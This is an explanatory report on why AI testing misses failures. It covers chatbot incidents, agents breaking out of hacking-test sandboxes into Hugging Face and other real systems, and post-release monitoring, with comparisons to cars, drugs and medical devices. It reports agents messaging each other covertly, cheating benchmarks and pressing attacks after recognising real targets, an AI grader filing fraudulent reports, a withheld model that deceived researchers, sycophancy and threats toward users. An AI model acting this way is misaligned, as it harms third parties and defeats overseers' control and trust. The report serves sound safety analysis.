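One remedy is to add protections while a model's scores are still some distance below the dangerous level, which leaves a safety margin for later gains. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set a sixfold margin in "effective compute", which combines the amount of training computation with improvements in how well developers use it. It required the company to test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to allow for better fine-tuning and tools.

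That margin was thin by the estimates of Davidson and co-authors. Many single techniques gave gains nearly as large as the whole margin, and some gave gains three times as large. Two techniques that each gave a factor of five would together give a factor of 25 if their effects multiplied. A model could also come close to a fourfold increase before its next test, leaving a factor of only about 1.5 for later discoveries. A margin works only if future gains are no larger than its designers had in mind and the score rises gradually enough to give warning. The second condition is doubtful for long tasks scored as all or nothing.

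Worst-case fine-tuning gives developers some evidence of how dangerous others could make a model after release. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. They trained it to stop refusing harmful requests. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to solve security challenges in a coding environment. The modified model did worse in both fields than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its "High" risk level in each. It added only a little to the biological capability already available from other open models. OpenAI cited these results as part of its reason for releasing the weights.

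This is much better evidence than a test of the version with its refusals intact, because attackers would not use that version. Relying on it means assuming that no outsider will do better than OpenAI's best attempt in 2025 while the weights remain in circulation. OpenAI had better training methods than most attackers, which supports the assumption in the short term, but over several years attackers will have newer methods, more data and stronger AI models to help them. The GPT-6 Astra experiment with Qwen did not add much ability, but it shows that one model can already make such changes to another.

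Developers who compare their model with other open models also assume that what is already available is an acceptable baseline. If each release is only slightly more capable than the last, every developer can truthfully report a small increase even as the total increase becomes large.

If a developer retests a model at intervals after release, the original test does not have to account for every later gain in capability. The developer repeats the test with the best methods known at the time and adds protections if the result has become worrying. This works if the model is retested more often than its capabilities improve and the developer hears about the best outside methods. OpenAI published its tripled ARC-AGI-3 score only 20 days after GPT-5.6's public release, so under a six-month schedule users could have access to untested capabilities for months. Also retesting whenever someone publishes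 a better scaffold or the developer adds a tool would be safer.

Thorough retesting is also expensive. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark twelve times, at six levels of effort in each of two scaffolds, at a total cost of about $359,000 at list prices. Every run exceeded the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. A developer with dozens of possibly dangerous abilities to check will have to decide which to retest, and will probably choose those it already considers dangerous.

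The developer must also be able to act on what it finds. A company that runs the model on its own computers can restrict a tool, block an account or withdraw the model. If the weights have been published, nobody can recall them, so a worrying result comes too late to prevent access, but the developer can still warn the people who defend the likely targets.

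## Chatbot and agent failures that testing did not prevent

A release can go wrong without any new capability. Developers' own accounts often let readers infer why testing did not prevent such failures. Sometimes nobody had tested for the problem, or a test had missed it. In other cases the company overruled a warning, or the system changed after the tests. Several cases combine two of these causes, and more testing of the same kind would rarely have helped.

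### Nobody tested for it: Bing's long conversations

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine on February 7, 2023, and opened it to a limited number of users. Microsoft and OpenAI, which supplied the model, had red-teamed it for harmful content, and Microsoft judged the results good enough for a preview. Within days, users posted conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them, sometimes while calling itself Sydney, its internal codename. In a two-hour conversation, it told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

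On February 15, Microsoft wrote that sessions of 15 or more questions could lead the chatbot to respond in a tone the company had not intended. Two days later, it limited users to five questions per session and 50 per day. The limits kept conversations to a length at which the chatbot had mostly behaved acceptably, but did not fix the model.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour would be impossible to discover in a laboratory. His claim seems too strong, because Roose found it by talking to the chatbot for an evening, and a paid tester could have done the same. Microsoft admitted that it had not fully foreseen people chatting with a search engine for entertainment. More single-question tests would not have revealed a fault that usually appeared after fifteen questions. Microsoft also had at least one hint, because in November 2022 someone with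 access to an earlier trial complained on a Microsoft support forum that Sydney was rude.

### A warning overruled: GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI had a clearer warning in April 2025, before it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests it ran before the update. Automated question sets measured mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests mainly covered what a malicious user could get out of the model. Experts held open-ended conversations with the model to judge how it felt to use. Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of ordinary users in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions of a product.

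The automated results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some of the experts thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. No test in the release process measured it either, although the company had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related ones, such as emotional reliance. OpenAI gave the favorable results more weight than the experts' concerns and released the update on April 24 and 25.

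The new version of GPT‑4o flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, April 27, three days after the rollout began, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about a day.

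OpenAI initially thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main training signal that kept sycophancy in check. One change added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which could reward sycophancy because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The A/B test had a similar weakness because it measured whether users liked the model. A larger test would have made OpenAI more confident that users liked it, which they probably did, but would not have exposed the sycophancy.

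OpenAI now calls the release "the wrong call". Whether it was unreasonable at the time depends partly on how often the experts had also been uneasy about harmless updates, which OpenAI does not report. If they were uneasy about every other update, their unease was weak evidence of a problem. But OpenAI could have taken a few days to find out what bothered them. It could have tested the old and new versions on a few hundred prompts in which a user proposes something foolish, which would probably have shown the difference.

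OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an early trial for volunteers. It also promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when the evidence is a matter of judgement and the A/B results look good. That promise may matter more than the new tests, which cover a fault OpenAI already knows about. Later the same year, a different fault, calculator hacking, reached users with GPT-5.1.

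### The system changed: Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, failed in July 2025 although its underlying model had not changed. Late on July 7, a software update added old instructions to the text Grok received with each post. Among them were instructions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI has not said what tests, if any, it ran on the model with these instructions.

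Over the following day, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. The posts were public, so users noticed quickly, and xAI switched off the replies about 16 hours after the update. Its engineers then tested the instructions to find which ones were responsible. They deleted the added text and replayed the threads that had led to the posts to check that the fix worked.

More tests of the model alone would not have caught this, because the problem came from text that other software added. A test of the complete chatbot with the update probably would have, since the offensive posts were common enough to cause a scandal within a day. xAI could have replayed a sample of recent threads before releasing the update, as it did afterwards. It also had reason to be careful. In May 2025, after an unauthorised change to its instructions, Grok had started bringing up "white genocide" in South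 Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI had promised stricter reviews of such changes.

### Tests that missed it: three faults in running Claude

Anthropic's trouble that summer also came from changes around its models, but it was much harder to see. Before such a change, the company normally ran benchmarks, safety tests and performance checks, had engineers try the system, and released the change to a small group first. As Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains, these checks let through three faults:

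- On August 5, 2025, a routing error began sending some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change on August 29 made it worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%.
- From August 25, a faulty setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into code.
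- In late August, engineers removed a workaround from the previous December because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug, which sometimes discarded the most likely next word.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the routing error began, and started deploying fixes on September 2. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so users' reports seemed to contradict each other. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

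Adding benchmark questions would have helped only if testers had added a very large number. Suppose the model normally scored 80% and the routing error turned half of the affected answers from right to wrong. When the error affected 0.8% of requests, the score would have fallen by only 0.4 percentage points. A tester would have needed about 160,000 questions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall. In the worst hour, the score would have fallen by 8 points, and about 450 questions would have been enough if they went through the same servers as customers' requests. The real effect on scores may have been even smaller, because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

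A narrower check can take far less effort. For example, a program can easily spot Thai characters in an answer to an English question, and Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. The company also developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live service.

### Agents that left their test environments

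In 2026, several developers found that their tests had caused harm. To measure how well a model can hack, testers give it a target inside an isolated computer environment, often with the model's usual safeguards switched off. This is safe only if the model cannot reach real systems.

The most serious incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release, on a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they found a way to leave each other messages on a shared internal service, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for solutions. They obtained credentials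 and a limited amount of private data. The research model was responsible for most of this activity.

The benchmark score would not have revealed any of this. Most of the agents had already found the correct answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face, which did not raise their scores.

In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and some forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was, and their staff repaired the service and allowed the tests to resume. On July 16, Hugging Face made public an intrusion into its systems. OpenAI's security team received an alert on July 19 and made the connection the next day, about eight weeks after the first signs. In its first announcement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) credited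 Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on those systems.

OpenAI had tested the isolation beforehand and considered it sound, but the testing missed a flaw and a warning went astray. Afterwards the company tightened the isolation, paused some of its training and extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

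OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. However, the company used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, so this result is weak evidence that the monitor would catch a different kind of incident in time.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its records of 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six runs, which made up three incidents, a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. The earliest incident was in April. Irregular, an outside company that runs such tests, had provided the test environment, and because of a misunderstanding, neither company realised that the environment was connected to the internet. In the worst incident, the model reached a database containing several hundred rows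 of live data.

Anthropic began the search on July 23, stopped all its hacking tests the same day and had identified all three incidents by July 24. By July 30 it had made contact with two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic plans to monitor test records continuously and to check its outside evaluators' systems more rigorously.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its instructions had told the models that they were offline. Those instructions explain why the models attacked real systems at first, but they are a less convincing excuse for what some of the models did later. The tests were meant to measure capability, but they also revealed how the models tended to act when they saw signs that a target was real. In all four runs of one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its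 target was real and carried on anyway. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. Only an unreleased research model stopped when it saw that its target was real.

Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May during tests run by the evaluator Irregular. It stopped once it identified the companies as real. Irregular says it told the affected developers in late July and has since fixed the known faults. Google confirmed the incidents on September 18. Several developers used Irregular, so the same weaknesses affected all of their tests.

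Government testers had a similar accident. Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, during the test in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people. The activity had begun three days earlier. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's count of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges. None succeeded, and the institute knows of no real-world harm.

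Other incidents took longer to come out. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised because its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June, during internal training and evaluation. The government learned of this almost three months later, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026).

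*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's public list had grown to 19 incidents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. The AI grader scoring the task did not consistently treat this as a problem and marked some of the responses correct. A grader like that can reward the behaviour that a safety test should catch. In the most recent incident on the list, from October 6, an AI grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found.

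More hacking tests of the same kind would not have prevented these incidents, because each additional run would have given an agent another chance to get out. Someone could have found the fault in Irregular's environment by trying to open an outside website from inside it before the first run. OpenAI's environment would have passed that check, because the agents had no direct connection to the internet and had to break through its controls. A realistic test of those controls would need an attacker about as skilled as the agents. OpenAI is now developing automated tests in which its own models attack the barriers.

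These incidents are weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would do the same, because the tests ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later measured how often models compromised infrastructure during this benchmark and found that ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could cut the rate more than a hundredfold.

Ordinary internal use can also expose failures that tests missed. In July 2026, OpenAI described how it had paused the internal release of a new model, built to work on long tasks, after such incidents. The company turned the failures into new tests and found that improving the model's results on them also made it safer in real use. This is good evidence that such tests measure something relevant, but OpenAI could write them only after the failures had happened.

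### A release that testing stopped

According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The company had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond the tasks they set.

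OpenAI gave up a model it had expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help. The company had released a GPT-4o update despite its experts' feeling that something was off. This time the evidence was much more specific, and the Hugging Face incident two months earlier may have made the company more cautious.

The public never used GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody can check the decision to withhold it against live use. The model might have deceived customers and deleted their files, or it may have misbehaved mainly in situations that testers had constructed. When a developer withholds a model, outsiders can seldom tell whether the developer prevented a failure or reacted to a false alarm. A false alarm delays the release and loses some sales, while a missed failure can harm millions of people, so a developer may reasonably accept quite a few false alarms.

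### Why these cases cannot give a miss rate

The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is unusual in being public. More often, a developer finds a fault in an early version, retrains the model and tests it again, and few people outside the company ever hear about it. The known cases prove that serious failures get past testing, but they cannot show how often, because the catches are missing from the record. Two invented developers illustrate the problem:

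| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws before testing | 1,000 | 20 |
| Flaws that testing caught | 990 | 10 |
| Flaws that reached users | 10 | 10 |

If Developer A's tests caught 99% of 1,000 flaws and Developer B's caught half of 20, the public would see ten failures from each. Those failures alone would not show which company tested better. A fall in public failures would not prove that testing had improved either, since the models might have started with fewer flaws.

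The record of failures after release is incomplete too. Anyone on X could see Grok's posts, whereas Anthropic took weeks to recognise a fault that affected one request in 125. If a chatbot is slightly too agreeable in private conversations, its users may enjoy it and never report it. The best-known failures are therefore probably more sudden and blatant than typical ones.

The number of known agent incidents also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic found its three because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search, and OpenAI learned of many of its own only months later. A rise in reported incidents during the second half of 2026 could come from more thorough searches rather than worse behavior by agents. Candid companies also look worse than secretive ones, and OpenAI and Anthropic appear so often here partly because they published detailed accounts of what went wrong.

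Even when a tester publishes a total, the rate depends on what the total includes. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, while AISI's 19 actions in 122 attempts come to roughly one for every six attempts. This difference does not necessarily mean that AISI's tests were thousands of times as dangerous, because AISI counted attempts at only two challenges, with internet access deliberately open. Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have got online, presumably including many in environments that had no fault.

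Incident databases and reporting requirements can make the list of flaws that testing missed more complete. Estimating the share of flaws that testing misses would also require developers to publish the ones it caught, including how many versions they held back or retrained and which flaw led to each decision.

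## Failure counts for driverless cars, medical software and drugs

AI developers rarely publish the flaws their tests catch, so nobody can calculate what share the tests miss. Makers of cars, medical devices and drugs seldom publish theirs either, but regulators list the products they have allowed onto the market and many of the problems that followed. Researchers can use those lists to calculate how often products fail after release, per mile driven or per product approved.

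### How far a car must drive

In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the cars would need to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

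Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so measuring their rates takes far fewer miles. The last column of the table gives the distance needed to record about 96 events, enough to estimate a rate to within 20%.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed if none occur | Miles needed to measure the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
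| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

Even a safe fleet could easily fail the 275-million-mile test, which requires driving that distance without a death. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have three deaths on average over that distance and a 5% chance of none. Cars half as deadly would pass 22% of the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

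### Waymo's average

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, accumulated the miles after release instead. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It counted 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 183 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% lower, at about 3 instead of 58.

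Waymo counted its own crashes, but it used reports that it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Other researchers can download the data and repeat the analysis. The figures for human drivers come from police records, and Waymo raised the injury figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. Crashes that set off an airbag were also down by 82%. Waymo did not adjust that figure, because nobody has estimated how many such crashes go unreported.

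An independent count was less favourable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the institute found driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers, but a higher crash rate in Austin. Waymo's figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes. Both counts could be right, since they cover different years and kinds of crash.

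Waymo's total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but the company does not claim to have shown that its cars cause fewer deaths. It considers the distance too short and does not report deaths separately. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

The count also combines every version of the software, because Waymo has too few miles on each one to assess it separately. It therefore describes a series of systems, most of which Waymo has replaced. It excludes freeways, where the company says it has driven too little for a useful comparison.

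### Closed lanes and school buses

Waymo had some of its most visible failures on freeways, where it began carrying passengers around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 occasions the following spring when Waymo cars entered construction zones. In April, six drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix. On May 18, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

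Waymo stopped using freeways, changed the software to recognise construction zones better and slow down in them, and resumed freeway trips on June 25. Every car had the fix by June 29. But Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. California barred Waymo from its freeways on November 11. Another concern was a car that tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. At the end of November it still had no fix that would let them return to freeways.

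Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn closures, so those incidents would not add to a count of injury crashes. Even if all 24 entries in spring and autumn had injured someone, and Waymo had included them in its comparison, the total would have risen from about 183 crashes to 207 and the reduction would have fallen from 82% to 80%. A fault that matters a great deal to someone repairing a closed lane at night can barely change an average over hundreds of millions of miles.

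The incidents also came in clusters. Seven cars with the same software can make the same mistake in the same area on the same day, which would be unlikely for seven human drivers. The distance driven therefore overstates the independent evidence about a particular situation.

Waymo's cars had a similar problem with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus with flashing red lights, as the law requires, but set off again while the lights were still flashing. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses, which may help explain the fault. Waymo updated the software in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents it listed happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*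 (2026).

Two other recalls in 2026 concerned situations that a tester could have described beforehand. One, in May, covered cars that might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads (NHTSA, 2026). Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the other, in November, followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's hand signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

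Roadworks, floods and school buses are ordinary hazards that Waymo surely knew about, but it failed to foresee how its software would behave in particular versions of them. Testing a list of named hazards does not reveal how the software will handle every version of each one. A repair can also pass the developer's checks and then fail on the road, as the construction and school-bus fixes did.

### Cruise's crash

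The best-known driverless crash began on October 2, 2023, when a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but struck her. It then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Pulling over after a minor collision is normally sensible, but it did harm here because the software had misunderstood what had happened. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and the state's motor vehicle department accused the company of withholding the part of the video that showed the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

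In its recall report, Cruise estimated that its software would have caused a similar collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company would have needed roughly 30 million to 300 million test miles to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such crash. Its cars had driven only about five million miles without a human driver. A simulation could have reproduced the crash in minutes, but only if someone had thought to include a pedestrian under the car.

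Earlier that year, Cruise had published a comparison in which its cars had fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over their first million driverless miles. The comparison may well have been correct, but it covered too few miles to provide much evidence about an event this rare.

### Recalls of medical AI

For medical software, researchers can count failures per product instead of per mile. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the agency's recall database. Nearly all had reached the market through a procedure that does not require a forward-looking test on patients. By November 2024, manufacturers had recalled 60 of the 950, or 6.3%. Most recalls concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement.

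Many devices were recalled more than once, so the researchers counted 182 recall events. Of these events, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices that went through the same procedure. The share of devices with a recall was much lower, at about 3.4% within a year of clearance and about 8% within five years.

The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for those with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after the researchers adjusted for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance. If manufacturers recalled 4% of validated devices, they would recall about 10% of unvalidated ones. The data cannot show whether this is because validation catches faults before release or because careful companies both run more studies and build better devices.

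A second study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls*, found a similar link among 903 devices, but it is only partly independent because it used the same regulator's records. It also estimated that devices with reports of incorrect use were 3.3 times as likely to be recalled at any given time. This estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 0.97, which would mean no increase, to 10.7. Tests of the software alone would not reveal that doctors were using it wrongly.

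A recall requires someone to notice a fault and a company to act on it. People have more chances to notice faults in a widely used device, which may partly explain why publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues had no count of how often doctors used each device, and they left out software updates that the manufacturer had not labelled as recalls. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

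### The sepsis model nobody recalled

A device can also perform badly for years without a recall. Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside evaluation of the model, based on 38,455 stays in their own hospital.

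Wong and colleagues measured how often Epic's sepsis model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. Random guessing would get this right 50% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63%. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%, while raising alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. About one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

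Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to adjust the alert level to their own patients. Adjusting it would change the balance between missed cases and false alarms but not the 63%, which does not depend on the alert level. Part of the gap probably comes from how each side defined sepsis and its onset. The study covered only one hospital system, so the model may have done better elsewhere.

This failure was common. The model missed two in three patients with sepsis, so a few hundred sepsis cases would have been enough to reveal the problem. It lasted because each doctor saw only a few patients at a time, and no single missed case looked like a software fault. The developer's figures also came from other patients, so a larger test of the same kind might only have produced a more precise estimate that was still wrong for these patients.

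### Drugs after compulsory trials

Drug companies face much stricter requirements. Before the FDA approves a new drug, the company normally has to test it on people and show that its benefits outweigh its risks. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) studied the 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the agency approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted later withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) and public safety announcements by the FDA.

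They found 123 events affecting 71 of the 222 products, or 32%. Half of the affected products went at least 4.2 years before their first event. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, so for nearly all of these drugs the FDA judged that the benefits still outweighed the newly discovered risk. As with Waymo's cars, a product can do more good than harm overall and still harm some people in a way its tests did not predict.

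Trial size explains much of this. In an earlier study, Downing and colleagues found that the main trials behind new drugs had a median of 760 patients. If 760 people take a drug that harms one user in 5,000, there is an 86% chance that none of them is harmed. If a million people take it, it will harm about 200 of them. Trials also tend to exclude patients who are very ill or take many other medicines, who may be most at risk.

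Drugs that the FDA approved early on limited evidence had about 2.2 times as many safety events as others, which is consistent with shorter or weaker trials missing more. But drugs reviewed in under 200 days, the quickest group, had fewer than half as many events as drugs with longer reviews. Review time is evidently a poor guide to the quality of the evidence.

Downing and colleagues counted actions by the regulator and left out side effects that nobody reported or that led only to a minor change in the label. Their 32% figure is not the share of side effects that trials miss, because the study did not count the dangers that trials had caught or the drugs that companies had abandoned.

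### How far the comparison carries

None of these percentages can serve as an estimate for a chatbot or a general-purpose agent. A third of drugs have a safety problem after years of compulsory trials, but this doesn't mean that AI models must do worse. Drug trials are slow because they need patients, and the body's reactions can take years to appear. A developer can run a million test conversations in days and study each answer immediately. For common failures that show up within one conversation, tests of AI models could in principle be much better than drug trials.

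Tests of a general-purpose AI model have more to cover than tests of a car, which has to reach an address without hitting anything, or a drug, which has a list of approved uses. Waymo could compare its crashes with those of human drivers because the police had been recording crashes for decades. Nobody has similar figures for how often a friend encourages someone's delusion or a human assistant deletes the wrong files. Without such figures, a developer can show that a new model does better than its last one, but not that it does better than the people or services it replaces.

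General-purpose models also change too quickly to build up a long record. A pill approved in 2001 is chemically the same ten years later, whereas OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 in the seven months to March 2026. If a model's problems took 4.2 years to surface, as with the typical affected drug, the developer would probably have replaced it several times by then. Waymo's practice of combining the records of different versions is reasonable for a driver that improves slowly. It is riskier for models that gain new abilities between versions, because the old record contains no attempts at things the old model could not do.

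Waymo put its June fix on every car within two weeks, faster than a drug company could reformulate a pill. But each new fix starts with almost no track record, and the closed-lane incidents returned.

The most important difference is that people deliberately search for an AI model's failures. This occasionally happens to cars too, as in 2023, when protesters in San Francisco disabled driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. But a protester has to walk up to each car, while a prompt that gets past a chatbot's safeguards can spread to thousands of people in an afternoon. Nobody gains by looking for the patients a drug will harm. A failure rate from ordinary use therefore predicts next year's drug injuries much better than it predicts attacks on a chatbot.

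The comparison works better when a business gives a general-purpose model one narrow job. A hospital that uses a model only to summarise discharge notes can define a serious error, count such errors in a random sample of its own notes, and repeat the count whenever the supplier changes the model. The Michigan researchers did this kind of check for sepsis, but ideally it would happen before hundreds of other hospitals have bought the same product.

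## What monitoring after release can and cannot establish

A hospital that uses a model for one narrow task can check a random sample of the model's work by hand. The developer of a general-purpose model has to look for many kinds of failure in millions of conversations a day, so software does most of the reading. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that nobody yet understands their limits well.

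Monitoring can draw on far more data than any test. A service might have three billion conversations a month, a monitor that catches 80% of cases of some failure, and reviewers who check everything it flags. If the reviewers confirm no cases in a month, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 800 million conversations. But the bound holds only if the service records the conversations, the monitor works as well as the developer thinks, and the reviewers recognise real cases.

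### From a conversation to a rollback

Monitoring starts with a log. For a chatbot, the log contains the user's messages, the replies and ideally the model version and the instructions in force at the time. An agent's log also needs the commands it issued, their results and the reasoning it wrote. Without a record of the instructions, engineers can't easily tell whether a failure came from the model or from its instructions. Faulty instructions set off Grok's antisemitic posts, for example. Many logs are deliberately incomplete, because some business customers have contracts under which the developer keeps no record of their conversations.

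Reading every conversation carefully would cost too much, so developers usually have a fast program select which ones to examine closely. OpenAI described such a system for biological threats when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. A fast classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, picks out conversations about biology. A slower reasoning model then judges whether the reply falls into a dangerous category. The developer also needs to check a random sample of the conversations the classifier passed over to learn what it misses. Random sampling can't replace the classifier because a rare failure may not appear in the sample.

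*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which Claude helps check its own conversations. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation and a score for how urgently a person should look. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to generate a few more words.

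On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, which also makes mistakes. If the stronger classifier caught 80% of harmful conversations, and self-assessment caught 78% of those and none of the rest, self-assessment would catch about 62% of all harmful conversations.

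Self-assessment may also miss misuse that the model failed to recognize. If a user has persuaded Claude that a piece of malware is a homework exercise, Claude may well report no misuse when it assesses itself. But Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

People then review a small part of what the software flags. OpenAI said in August 2025 that a small team reviews conversations in which a user seems to be planning to harm others, and that the team can ban the account. If the team sees an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company may refer the case to the police.

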